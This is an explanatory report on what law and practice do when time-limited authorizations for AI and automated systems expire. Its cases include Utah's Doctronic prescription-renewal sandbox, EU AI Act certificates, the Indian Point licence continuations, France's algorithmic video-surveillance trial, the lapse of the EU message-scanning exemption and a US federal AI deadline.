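# What should happen to an AI deployment when a time-limited authorization expires

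## What is a time-limited authorization, and which AI systems have one?

A time-limited authorization is an official permission to sell, run or use something, and it ends on a date fixed in advance. Driving licences work this way, and so do the permissions behind some AI systems. Doctronic, an AI service that renews prescriptions for people in Utah, has one. A patient picks a medicine from a list of about 190, answers a few questions and pays $4. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the plan is for the company's doctors to check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 after they do. From then on, the AI works alone and passes a case to a clinician only under conditions written into its rules.

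State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, and Doctronic could launch only because Utah allows officials to waive state laws for promising AI products, as Perrone reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The waiver is a contract, which the state published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025. For twelve months from signature, the state's licensing division would take no action against the company for letting its AI renew prescriptions. The contract doesn't cover Doctronic's free medical chatbot or its $39 video visits with doctors, so the end date applies only to prescription renewals.

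According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office would decide whether to continue the pilot past October 2026, and renewal was not automatic. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) still described the pilot as running under such an agreement on 1 December 2026, five weeks after the first term ended, which implies that the office extended it.

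### Ending a permission and ending a use

An authorization is permission from a public authority, or from a body that the authority recognises, to sell, run or use a system. It expires automatically on its end date, but revocation requires someone to decide to end it early. In Utah, either the office or the company can do so at any time and for any reason. In April 2026, the state's medical licensing board wrote to the office and strongly recommended suspending the pilot (Hooper Lundy, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*, 2026), but the pilot continued.

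Inaction has opposite results in the two cases. An authority that could revoke a permission and does nothing leaves the system running, while an authority that does nothing before an expiry date lets the permission lapse. (Some laws soften this with a continuation rule, which keeps an old permission in force while a renewal application is pending.)

A product does not necessarily go out of use when its authorization expires or is revoked. A market withdrawal stops further supply, but copies already in use may stay in use. A recall takes those copies out of use too, which for software means disabling them. If a hospital has installed a program that reads scans, for example, its radiologists can keep using it after a market withdrawal but not after a recall. The terms in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on AI, can be confusing because an assessment body that revokes a certificate under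 the Act "withdraws" it. Whether expiry leads to a market withdrawal or a recall depends on the law behind each permission. In Utah, the waiver ends and the ordinary prescribing rules apply again.

A provider is an organisation that develops and supplies a model or system. A deployer uses the system in its own work or offers it to its own customers. If a hospital's records software sends each doctor's dictation to a language model and files the summary it returns, the company that trained the model is a provider and the hospital is a deployer. The records software is a downstream system because it fails, or starts to behave differently, if the model becomes unavailable.

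A model is also only one part of a system. The Australian government's standard, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Decommission*, applies decommissioning to the entire production system and distinguishes it from retiring a model within that system. Public permissions mostly apply to systems and uses, so a company can replace the model in a permitted service while the permission remains in force, or lose permission for one use while the same model remains in use elsewhere.

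### Three ways a model reaches its users

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with the software that runs it. Who can shut the model down depends largely on who holds that file.

Most people use models that run on the provider's servers. They type into an app, or their software sends requests over the internet, and the model file never leaves the provider's control. If the authorization for such a model expired, an authority would need to deal only with the provider, which could stop answering requests from everyone or from one country or customer.

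Banks, hospitals and government departments often want a private copy instead, on their own machines or a cloud company's, to keep their data inside a boundary they control. The provider knows who has the model and has a contract with them. But only the customer or the cloud company can turn it off, unless the provider has built in a licence check that blocks the software after a set date. On a network with no outside connection, the check has to rely on the customer's own clock.

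Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run them without the provider. The provider can take down the download page but cannot delete or disable copies already downloaded, and nobody keeps a list of who has them. An end date on the provider's permission would therefore bind only the provider, unless the law also forbade use and an authority could find the users.

A single model can be distributed by more than one of these routes, so a provider told to switch it off may be able to do so for only some of its users. Draft legislation that Utah's AI office posted on 24 November 2026 takes the ability to switch a system off into account when defining who is responsible for it. The draft covers clinical systems that act before a clinician has reviewed the output. Nonalgorithmic reports that it would treat whoever controls such a system as a health care provider, open to malpractice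 suits, and that control includes the practical ability to disable the system. A hospital with its own copy could fall under that wording as easily as the developer.

### The dated permissions that exist now

Certificates for high-risk systems have the longest terms in the AI Act. They are issued by a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state. According to the European Commission's *Article 44*, a certificate is valid for up to five years for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices (Annex I of the Act), and up to four years for AI with listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and border control (Annex III). The provider can apply for extensions, each subject to the same limit, which the body grants on the basis of a re-assessment, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 44 Certificates*.

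These certificates matter less at present than their place in the law suggests. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national assessment arrangements were late, according to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, Mills writes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). A full-length Annex III certificate issued on 2 December 2027 would run until December 2031. Mills also notes that the standard route for Annex III systems is internal control. Under this route, the provider checks its own system, and no outside body issues a certificate that could expire. Most AI systems for hiring or credit scoring will therefore probably never have a certificate.

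The EU has shorter permissions for systems still under test. Article 60 of the Act lets a provider test a high-risk system on real people, outside any special test programme, once the national market surveillance authority has approved the plan. In the 2024 text, the test may last six months, and the provider may extend it once by six more if it notifies the authority beforehand and gives reasons. Where national law permits, a plan counts as approved if the authority has not answered within 30 days.

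A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme in which a company tests a product under special terms. The EU's sandboxes have no fixed maximum length. The national authority sets a period that suits the project and may extend it. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the 2026 amendments widened the scope for real-world testing and allow the Commission's AI Office to set up an EU-level sandbox.

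American sandboxes differ more from one another. Utah's limits changed during Doctronic's first term. The company's contract allowed one extension of up to twelve months. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), in effect since 6 May 2026, lets the office grant two, so the maximum is now 36 months in total. A company must request an extension at least 30 days before its term ends, and the office must answer before the term expires. Texas's 2025 AI law allows an initial 36 months, which the state can extend for good cause. Arizona and Delaware also have sandboxes, and a federal bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025 would permit waivers of federal rules for up to ten years, Hooper Lundy notes.

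Two older kinds of permission also cover AI. California's Department of Motor Vehicles has issued two-year permits for testing driverless cars on public roads. A US federal agency may not run an information system, AI or otherwise, until a senior official accepts the security risk by signing an authorization to operate. The official sets the end date, usually about three years out, and can omit it if the agency monitors the system continuously. This authorization concerns the security of the system and the agency's data much more than the quality of the AI's answers.

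| Permission | Issuer | Longest first term | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU certificate, Annex I system | Notified body | 5 years | On request, after re-assessment, up to 5 years each time |
| EU certificate, Annex III system | Notified body | 4 years | On request, after re-assessment, up to 4 years each time |
| EU real-world test (Article 60) | Market surveillance authority | 6 months | One further 6 months, on notice with reasons |
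| EU regulatory sandbox | National authority | No fixed maximum | Authority may extend |
| Utah sandbox agreement | AI policy office with the regulating agency | 12 months | Up to two extensions of 12 months |
| Texas sandbox | Department of Information Resources | 36 months | Extension for good cause |
| California driverless test permit | Department of Motor Vehicles | 2 years | On application |
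| US federal authorization to operate | Senior official of the agency | Set by the official, often 3 years | New authorization, or no end date under continuous monitoring |

Most general-purpose models, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are missing from the table because they have no dated public permission. The AI Act puts duties on their providers, but no authority certifies the models for a fixed term, and the United States does not license them. A product built on one, such as a federal agency's chatbot, can still have a dated permission. Otherwise, the provider sets the dates that matter. It announces that it will withdraw a model (deprecation) and names the day the model will stop responding to requests (retirement). It chooses that day for its own reasons and can move it.

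### Why authorities set an end date, and what makes it hard to keep

Utah's officials mostly justify the time limit by saying that they do not yet know what the rule should be. The Utah Department of Commerce wrote of another prescription pilot that a twelve-month trial lets the state collect data on real effects before it makes permanent changes to the law. The products also change quickly, so an approval with no end date would become more outdated with every update. During Doctronic's first year, the office changed the condition for relaxing doctors' checks from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 in each group of medicines, and removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the list.

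The remaining argument is that an end date shifts the burden of acting from the authority to the company. To revoke a permission, an authority usually has to build a case that something is wrong, often against a company that knows far more about the product. When a permission expires, the company must ask to continue. Utah's statute reinforces this by giving participants no expectation of a property right or a licence.

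In Doctronic's case, the expiration date may have prompted little review. The twelve months began when the agreement was signed, but the service opened only in January 2026. Progress from one stage to the next depended on results, but the end date was fixed. After about three months, every request still needed a licensed practitioner's approval and the state had no robust evidence of benefit, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctors were still reviewing every order when Perrone wrote in July. From January through September, the service received 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. The deadline for requesting an extension fell in late September, but Nonalgorithmic reported in November that the state was only then checking the company's safety figures, with ten volunteer clinicians and no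 official auditor.

A longer term would have produced more evidence, but more people would also have come to rely on the service. Doctronic's refills cover at most 90 days, so if the service had stopped in October, its patients would have needed another way to get refills within about three months, and they could still have gone to a doctor. Stopping is harder after four or five years, when a hospital may have retrained its staff around a system, let older contracts lapse and connected other software to it. Most of the people a stop would harm were not yet users when the authority chose the expiry date.

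Utah may soon face a more serious version of this problem. Under the November draft, clinical AI that acts without a clinician's prior review could operate in the state only under one of these temporary agreements. The current extension rule would limit even a successful system to three years, with no permanent permit available afterward, and the agreement would probably expire when more patients depended on the system than ever before.

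## What does the law say happens when a permission runs out?

The law commonly treats an expired permission in four ways. It may require everything the permission covered to stop at once, keep the old permission in force while the authority considers a renewal, give users a fixed time to leave, or exempt copies that people already have. A single statute can combine these. The EU's AI Act leaves readers to infer part of the answer.

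### The four default rules

An immediate stop suits a system whose assessment is unfinished. Article 46 of the AI Act lets a national authority authorize a high-risk system before its assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. The authorization lasts only for a limited period while the assessment continues, according to the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu. In an emergency, police may start using the system before requesting authorization. If the authority then refuses, they must stop immediately and discard the system's results, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.46*.

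A continuation rule protects the holder of a permission when the authority is slow to decide on renewal. The best-known version is in section 558(c) of the US Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. If the holder has applied for renewal in time, the old licence "does not expire until the application has been finally determined by the agency", in the words of the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*. The application must also be "sufficient", meaning complete under the agency's rules, and the licence must cover a continuing activity. Some states have their own versions. The Maine Legislature's *§10002. Expiration* has almost the same wording but leaves out the condition about continuing activity. Utah's sandbox law instead requires the AI office to answer before the term ends.

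A claim can fail if the permit does not cover a continuing activity. In *Miami MDS Company v. Federal Communications Commission* (1994), companies argued that their permits to build transmission stations had continued by law after officials refused to extend them. The court disagreed because building a station is a task with an end. A permit for a single AI trial might fail for the same reason, while a permit to run a prescription service would probably qualify. A permit can qualify even if its term is short. *Sec. 377.2 Applicability of part*, a US aviation rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, applies section 558(c) to temporary authorizations, though the regulator can end an extension at any time if it has legal grounds.

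Wind-down periods benefit users by letting existing use continue for a fixed time, though nobody new may start. The AI Act has no such period for an expired certificate. The closest provision is Article 36, which covers a notified body that closes down. The body's certificates may stay valid for nine months if another body agrees in writing to take over the systems and reassesses them within that time. The 2026 amendments also gave providers of older generative AI systems four months, until 2 December 2026, to start marking their output as artificial. But that period was for meeting a new duty, and nobody had to stop using a system when it ended.

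The remaining rule exempts units already sold or in use. Product law often applies its requirements when a product goes on the market, and a unit that was lawful then stays lawful. So buyers can rely on what they bought, and authorities don't have to trace every owner. But old units can stay in service long after the authority would have refused to approve a new one.

### How Indian Point ran past its licence dates

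Two nuclear reactors north of New York City show how long a continuation rule can keep a licence in force past its end date. The 40-year licences for Indian Point Units 2 and 3 were due to end on 28 September 2013 and 12 December 2015, respectively. Their owner, Entergy, applied in April 2007 to run both for 20 more years. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulation that applies section 558(c) to reactors, an application is timely if it arrives at least five years before the licence ends. Entergy filed about 17 months before that deadline for Unit 2.

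The commission did not finish its review within five years. It set a schedule in July 2007 and revised it nine times between January 2008 and June 2016, according to the letters listed in the NRC's *Indian Point Nuclear Generating Unit Nos. 2 and 3*. For part of that period it issued no renewals to any reactor because it was rewriting one of its rules. When Unit 2 passed its license's expiration date, it became the first American reactor to enter this kind of extra time, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA).

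Both reactors were still licensed. *Indian Point 3 Timely Renewal* (2015), a post from the commission's blog republished on Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire, explained that Unit 3 would continue to operate under its existing licence. The old conditions therefore still bound Entergy, and the commission could still enforce them.

The NRC (2018) announced the renewals on 17 September 2018, more than eleven years after the application. By then Unit 2 had run almost five years past its original expiry date and Unit 3 about two years and nine months. The new licences lasted until 30 April 2024 and 30 April 2025, but both Indian Point reactors closed four years early, Unit 2 on 30 April 2020 and Unit 3 on 30 April 2021. They closed under a settlement that Entergy had reached in January 2017 with New York State and the environmental group Riverkeeper, not because a licence had expired or a renewal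 had been refused.

When Unit 3's license reached its expiration date, Entergy said the plant produced about 25% of the power used in New York City and Westchester County. An immediate shutdown would have forced the region to replace that power because the regulator was late, even though the regulator had not found the plant unsafe. But the rule also removed the deadline for a decision. Once Entergy had filed on time, the plant could keep running however long the commission took, and the plant's opponents had no date they could rely on.

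### What lapses when an EU certificate expires

The AI Act has no rule that keeps a certificate valid past its expiry date. An extension depends on a re-assessment, so a pending application does not extend the certificate. Under the European Commission's text of Article 44, any supplements to the certificate expire with it.

Once the certificate expires, the provider can no longer rely on it to supply new copies. Under the Act, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on the market or into service, and for some systems only a notified body can carry out that assessment. Article 44 does not require a hospital or airport that already has the system to stop using it. The most likely reading is that expiry works like a market withdrawal, ending new supply while existing use continues until the provider or an authority acts. No court has tested this reading because the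 duties behind the certificates have not yet begun.

The reading works best for software that a customer installs. If the system runs on the provider's servers, the provider supplies it again every day, and it is hard to tell which customers are existing users. Someone who renews a monthly subscription after the expiry date could count as an existing user or a new one. The Act's 2026 recitals refer to individual "units" of an AI system, a word that fits a scanner much better than an online service.

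The provider's duties may still require existing use to stop. According to the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider with reason to think its system does not conform to the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers.

Whether an expired certificate triggers that duty is open to argument. A system can still meet every technical requirement the day after its certificate expires, so the provider could argue that only the paperwork has lapsed and that finishing the renewal is the right correction. An authority could reply that a system of this type conforms only if it has a valid assessment. The provider decides first whether the duty applies, and it usually has the most to lose from stopping the system.

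### What the authorities can order

A national market surveillance authority can act by two main routes, one of which is for formal defects. The European Commission's *Article 83* lists these defects, which include a missing or wrongly applied CE marking (the mark that declares a product compliant), a missing declaration of conformity and a failure to register the system. An expired certificate isn't on the list, although a provider that kept putting the mark on new copies would probably commit one of the listed faults. The authority first sets a deadline for the provider to fix the defect. It may restrict sales or order a withdrawal or recall only if the defect persists, and the measure must be proportionate.

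The other route, set out in the European Commission's *Article 79*, is for systems that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority must evaluate the system against the whole Act. If the system fails, the authority must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. An operator that doesn't comply faces a provisional ban, withdrawal or recall on the national market. Other countries' authorities and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaches one of the Act's outright prohibitions. An expired certificate doesn't trigger this process automatically, because it is weak evidence of danger.

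The 2026 amendments gave the Commission's AI Office sole charge of many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of those inside very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still oversee products under Annex I, such as medical devices. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the office can enforce its orders with daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or worldwide turnover.

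General-purpose models themselves have no certificate that can expire. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission's AI Office may hold talks with the provider first, and a provider that ignores the request risks a fine. The Commission has to start this process and justify it, so a model that nobody objects to can stay on the market indefinitely.

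### What the 2026 Regulation postponed, and what it left older systems

According to the official text, the postponed dates for high-risk systems apply only to Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III of the Act. These sections contain the rules on which systems count as high-risk, the technical requirements, and the duties of providers and deployers, including Article 20. Article 44 is in Section 5 and was not postponed. Neither was Article 79, which has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*. An authority can therefore already use the recall procedure, but most of the requirements that a high-risk system could fail do not yet apply. Steptoe notes that the prohibitions and the duties on general-purpose models continued to apply.

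The same Regulation rewrote Article 111's treatment of older systems. If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the relevant date, the Act will apply to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under Recital 39, a provider that lawfully sold or put into service one unit before that date may keep supplying others of the same type and model without certification, provided the design stays the same. Recitals guide interpretation and are not binding, but authorities and courts will probably follow this one.

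A company that sells a single unit of an Annex III system on 1 December 2027, the day before the duties begin, could therefore sell identical units for years without a certificate, and so without an expiry date. The exemption also gives the company a reason to avoid improving the product, or to argue that each improvement is too small to end the exemption.

Some older systems do have a deadline. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. AI components put in place before 2 August 2027 in the EU's own large-scale IT systems must comply by 31 December 2030, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*. General-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply by 2 August 2027, according to the European Commission's published answers to questions. The prohibitions apply to systems of any age.

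### A certificate that ends on 1 June

Biometric systems are the best example because they are the only Annex III category for which the Act currently involves notified bodies. Suppose a company sells software that identifies people from camera footage. Three airports run it on their own servers, and a fourth has signed a contract but has not received it. The software's certificate expires on 1 June 2032. The company applied for renewal in March, and the notified body has not decided.

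| Rule | Three airports using it on 2 June | Fourth airport | New sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate stop | Must switch it off | May not install it | Not allowed |
| Continuation | May use it until the body decides | May install it | Allowed until the body decides |
| Six-month wind-down | May use it until 1 December | May not install it | Not allowed |
| Exemption for units in use | May use it with no end date | May not install it | Not allowed |
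| AI Act, on the likeliest reading | May use it unless the company or an authority acts | May not install it | Not allowed until renewal |

The March application matters only under the continuation rule, and only if the company filed it early enough. A March filing meets a 30-day deadline like Utah's. If the law required six months' notice, the company missed the deadline and the certificate ended on 1 June.

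Continuation also only postpones the abrupt stop. If the notified body refuses the renewal on 20 July, the old certificate ends that day and the three airports may have to switch off the software with no notice, unless the law adds a wind-down period. Under the exemption, by contrast, the airports could keep using the software until an authority ordered a recall, even if the body refused renewal because it found that the software often misidentifies people.

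Under the AI Act, the company has two other possible ways to resume sales. It could ask the national authority for a temporary authorization under Article 46, though it would need an exceptional reason such as public security. It might also be able to assess the product itself instead of using the notified body. Article 43 allows this for providers of biometric systems that have applied the EU's harmonised standards. If those standards exist by 2032 and cover all the requirements, the company could in principle drop the renewal and declare for itself that the product meets the same requirements.

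### Legal protections that slow enforcement

An authority that wants to stop the three airports has to make a decision, which is subject to legal safeguards. In the United States, section 558(c) requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice of the facts and a chance to comply before it begins proceedings to revoke. The agency may skip both steps if the holder acted wilfully or if public health, interest or safety requires it. Under the AI Act, a notified body that wants to suspend or withdraw a certificate must act proportionately, give reasons, and leave the certificate in place if the provider fixes the problem by a deadline. The provider can appeal.

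Under Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, an authority must give a company at least 10 working days to respond before ordering a recall, except in urgent cases. Article 79 then allows up to 15 working days for compliance. Even with the minimum response period, the two steps can take five weeks, and the evaluation comes before that. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces a recital that gives providers of general-purpose models the same procedural rights. Before formally finding a breach, the AI Office must also send the company its preliminary findings and give it access to the file.

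If a certificate runs out on 1 June, the company has no revocation to contest. It can still contest a refusal to renew or a later recall.

Courts can cause further delay by suspending a decision while they hear an appeal. American judges consider whether the company is likely to win, whether it would suffer harm that money can't repair, and how a suspension would affect other people and the public interest. In the EU, challenging an AI Office decision does not automatically suspend it, but Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Court of Justice order a suspension. National courts hear challenges to orders from national authorities, under national rules. Widespread use of a system can help a company get a suspension, because the company can point to the hospitals or airports that a sudden stop would disrupt.

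A court can keep a system on by suspending a recall, but suspending a refusal to renew doesn't give the company a new certificate, and under the AI Act the old one has already ended. An American licence holder would be in a stronger position if a court suspended a refusal, because it could argue that its application was undecided again and that section 558(c) had therefore revived the old licence.

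## What has happened when dated permissions for automated systems ran out?

The AI Act's certificates are too new to have expired, so the evidence has to come from other permissions. Permissions for automated systems have reached their end dates in France, the EU and Utah, and US federal agencies have passed a deadline for stopping AI that lacks basic safeguards. It isn't clear that any of these dates permanently ended the use of a system. French lawmakers revived their permission after a gap, large technology companies carried on after the EU permission lapsed, and Utah appears to have extended its permission.

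### The French video surveillance trial

In 2023, France's law for the 2024 Paris Olympics authorized a trial of software that analyses security camera footage for behaviour that might signal danger. The trial also covered other sports, recreational and cultural events, and it continued after the Games. It ended in March 2025, according to *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique et logiciels de reconnaissance faciale*, a written question to the interior minister from Bouloux, a member of parliament.

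The Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, reviewed the trial and found the results too limited and fragmentary to justify either making the software permanent or abandoning it. It blamed the trial's conditions for this and saw several reasons for extending the trial.

The government also wanted to extend the trial until 2027, and got parliament to approve an amendment to a transport security bill that would have done so. The Constitutional Council, which checks French laws against the constitution, struck down the extension on 24 April 2025, after the trial had ended.

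The Council objected on procedural grounds, which La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital-rights group that campaigns against the software, described in a filing for a later case. An amendment at first reading must have at least an indirect link to the bill it amends, and the Council found no such link between the camera trial and transport security. The Council did not decide whether the surveillance itself was acceptable, so the government could try again with a more suitable bill.

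France used a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics to try to renew the trial. A committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, was still examining that bill in its 2025–26 session, so the trial had no legal basis for at least six months. Stopping was probably easy because earlier permissions had covered particular events and lasted a few weeks at most. It is therefore unlikely that any police force or transport operator had come to rely on the software every day.

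In the committee, one speaker argued that the authorities had had too little time to prepare the first trial and that more testing would show what the technology could do. The same speaker defended a limit. The extension in the bill would stop in 2028, before the Games it was supposed to serve, because an experiment should not go on forever. (La Quadrature gives the end date of this extension as 2027.)

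Parliament postponed the trial's end date again before it arrived. Article 50 of a 2026 security law known as RIPOST extends the trial until 2030, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026). The Constitutional Council approved almost all of that law in the summer.

The new law also allows much more than the original trial did. Authorities may now use the software around buildings and public places that face a particular risk of terrorism or serious violence, which a ministerial order will list. Each permission can last three months, and officials can renew it for as long as the threat persists. The list could be long, because under the earlier rules officials found sufficient risk at Taylor Swift concerts, the NRJ Music Awards and Paris Saint-Germain football matches. It will be harder to stop using the software in 2030 at a railway station that has used it continuously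 for three years than it was at a concert venue in 2025.

La Quadrature calls this a strategy of small steps and argues that the word "experimental" no longer fits. The group is an opponent, but the dates support its argument. La Quadrature also notes that the committee that evaluated the first trial had doubted the software's usefulness, and that the government had not made clear whether the same committee would evaluate the next trial.

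### Message scanning after the EU exemption lapsed

Some email and messaging companies scan private messages for images of child sexual abuse. One common method converts each image into a digital signature, called a hash, and compares it with a database of hashes of known abuse images. Companies also use AI classifiers to look for new abuse images and for adults grooming children.

The legal problem began on 21 December 2020, when the EU's privacy rules for electronic communications started to cover webmail and messaging apps. Facebook suspended its scanning, according to heise online's *Chat control*. Reports of child sexual abuse from EU-based services fell by 58% over 18 weeks, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *EU Failure on Child Safety*. The foundation works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet and campaigns for a permanent law allowing scanning.

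Regulation 2021/1232 exempted voluntary scanning from the privacy rules for three years. Lawmakers intended it as a stopgap until they agreed on a permanent law, which the Commission proposed in May 2022. They had not agreed by 2024, so they extended the exemption to 3 April 2026.

An attempt to extend the exemption a second time failed. The Commission asked for two more years, while the European Parliament wanted the exemption to end in August 2027 and have a narrower scope. Talks with the Council, which represents the member states' governments, produced no deal. On 26 March 2026, the Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions (European Parliament, *Child sexual abuse online*, 2026), and the exemption expired eight days later.

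Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap responded in a joint statement that they would "continue to take voluntary action" on their messaging services, though they acknowledged that the expiry had made the legal position less clear (Microsoft, *Reaffirming our commitment to child safety*, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said that without a legal basis companies could no longer search private messages for abuse, but an industry insider replied that scanning was not necessarily illegal, heise online reported. Lawyers said the law was unclear and the four companies faced a growing risk of legal challenges (Tar, *Platforms face EU legal 'gray zone'*, 2026).

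German police had expected the expiry to hurt their investigations, and the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) warned of a drastic fall in the reports it receives from American companies through a US clearing house. But Meister found in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (2026) that the BKA still received more than 10,000 reports a month. The number fell slightly, but it had often fluctuated before, and the BKA could not establish a concrete link with the end of the exemption. About half the reports did not concern a crime.

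The German figures don't establish Meister's conclusion that the EU does not need a law on voluntary scanning, because some of the large companies were still scanning, citing other grounds that included the EU's Digital Services Act and their own terms of service. The figures therefore show what happens when a permission ends but the activity continues. The fall in 2020 is better evidence of what happens when a large company stops, although the two figures cover different areas and the foundation that published the 2020 figure takes a side in the debate.

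Facebook's parent company suspended scanning during the legal gap in 2020 but continued it during a similar gap in 2026. By then, the companies had operated under an exemption for almost five years, and lawmakers had already extended it once. Four of the companies also announced their decision to continue together, which may have made each one feel less exposed. None of them held an individual licence that a regulator could refuse to renew. To stop the scanning, a data protection authority would have had to bring a case against each company.

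### How the exemption came back

Lawmakers restored the exemption less than four months after it lapsed. The member states' governments sent the proposal back to the Parliament for a second reading, in which a text passes automatically unless a majority of all members votes to reject or amend it. On 9 July, 314 members voted for rejection and 276 against, but rejection needed 360 votes, according to EDRi's *The "Chat Control 1.0" saga* (2026). More than 100 members did not vote, which had the same effect as voting against rejection.

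The default outcome had therefore reversed. The permission lapsed in March because no agreement was reached, but it returned in July because opponents did not gather the 360 votes needed to block it. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups that opposes the scanning, objects that the vote was held at the last session before the summer break, under an urgent procedure that bypassed the responsible committee.

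The lapse gave opponents of scanning a chance to change the terms. The Parliament added protection for end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports that the new exemption therefore does not cover apps such as WhatsApp and Signal. Three other amendments would have limited scanning to specific suspects or banned searches for new images and for grooming. Each received more votes for than against but fell short of the 360 needed. The governments completed their approval on 23 July, according to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3755/26* (2026).

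The new law, Regulation 2026/1881, took effect on 31 July 2026 and runs until 3 April 2028. Its recitals support the Commission's view of the gap. They state that since December 2020, general data protection law alone has not been enough for voluntary scanning, and companies have also needed an exemption or a suitable national law (European Parliament and Council of the EU, *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC*, 2026). The recitals also reject the argument that companies may continue because they were already scanning before the privacy rules covered them.

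The same law nevertheless gives companies more time to comply if their tools were already running. Normally, a company must consult its data protection authority about a scanning technology before relying on the exemption. A company that was using the technology before 31 July without having finished this process has eight months to comply, provided it starts the consultation within one month and cooperates. A company that switched off a tool in April gets this grace period only if it started using the tool again before 31 July. The law does not backdate the exemption, so companies that scanned during the gap could still face legal claims over those months.

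The same dispute may recur when the exemption next expires, in April 2028. Negotiators were still working on the permanent law when the exemption returned, and the Internet Watch Foundation warns that companies could face the same uncertainty again. Companies that expect another extension also have little reason to prepare to stop.

### The April 2026 deadline for US agencies

US federal agencies faced a deadline on 3 April 2026, the same day the EU exemption expired. By then, they had to apply minimum risk management practices to each use of "high-impact AI", meaning AI that could have significant effects when deployed, or end that use. The practices include testing before deployment, impact assessments, monitoring for harm and staff training. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had issued this requirement a year earlier in memorandum M-25-21.

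An agency that completed the required work by the deadline could keep its existing system with no new end date, so the deadline differed from a permission that expires whatever the holder does. Mondaq's *White House memorandum elaborates on prior executive order* also describes two ways to keep a system that had not met every requirement. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or impede critical operations. The officer had to certify each waiver every year and could revoke it. A small, short pilot could be exempt if the officer certified it, people could opt in or out where possible, and the agency followed the minimum practices where practicable.

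FedScoop, a government technology news site, asked 28 agencies how they had responded. It reported that some had met the requirements, including the Departments of Labor, State and Veterans Affairs, NASA, the General Services Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency. Others had reclassified some of their systems or still had work to finish, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely.

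If an agency reclassifies a tool as not high-impact, it no longer has to meet the minimum practices or stop using the tool by the deadline, even if the tool has not changed. Some of these decisions may have been correct, because an agency could have labelled too many systems as high-impact at first. But an agency also has an incentive to reclassify a useful system that would fail the tests. It is unclear how many systems agencies stopped, exempted or reclassified, so it is hard to judge how much effect the deadline had.

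A deadline like this can be useful even if few systems stop. To meet the requirements, agencies had to test their systems and assess the effects, and some might have postponed that work without a deadline. The threat of a stop is strongest where someone outside the agency can check both the work and how a system is classified. Under M-25-21, agency officials made the first decision on both.

### Utah's prescription pilot

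Utah apparently extended its agreement with Doctronic when the first term ended in October 2026, and a second extension could keep the pilot going until October 2028.

The reason for that decision was probably that the state still had little evidence about how the AI performed on its own, which the pilot was supposed to test. Fear of disrupting patients is an unlikely explanation, because few people had come to depend on the service.

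The Sénat's review of the French cameras followed similar reasoning. Both trials reached their end dates before answering the questions that justified them, and the lack of an answer became a reason to continue. This weakens one of the main arguments for end dates, which is that they force a decision on the evidence. If authorities extend a trial whenever the results are thin, the operator has less reason to collect good results quickly. An authority could reduce this problem by stating at the start what evidence it will need and what it will do if that evidence is missing.

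### What the cases have in common

Some of these permissions belong in more than one category, because the outcome on the end date differed from the outcome a few months later. The table sorts them by what happened first.

| First outcome | Case | End date | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | French video surveillance trial | March 2025 | Parliament revived it, then widened it and extended it to 2030 |
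| Extended | EU scanning exemption, first term | 2024 | New end date of 3 April 2026 |
| Extended (probably) | Utah prescription pilot | October 2026 | Still running on 1 December 2026 |
| Made permanent | None | – | – |
| Continued without clear permission | Message scanning by large companies in the EU | 3 April 2026 | Lawmakers restored the exemption from 31 July 2026 to 3 April 2028 |
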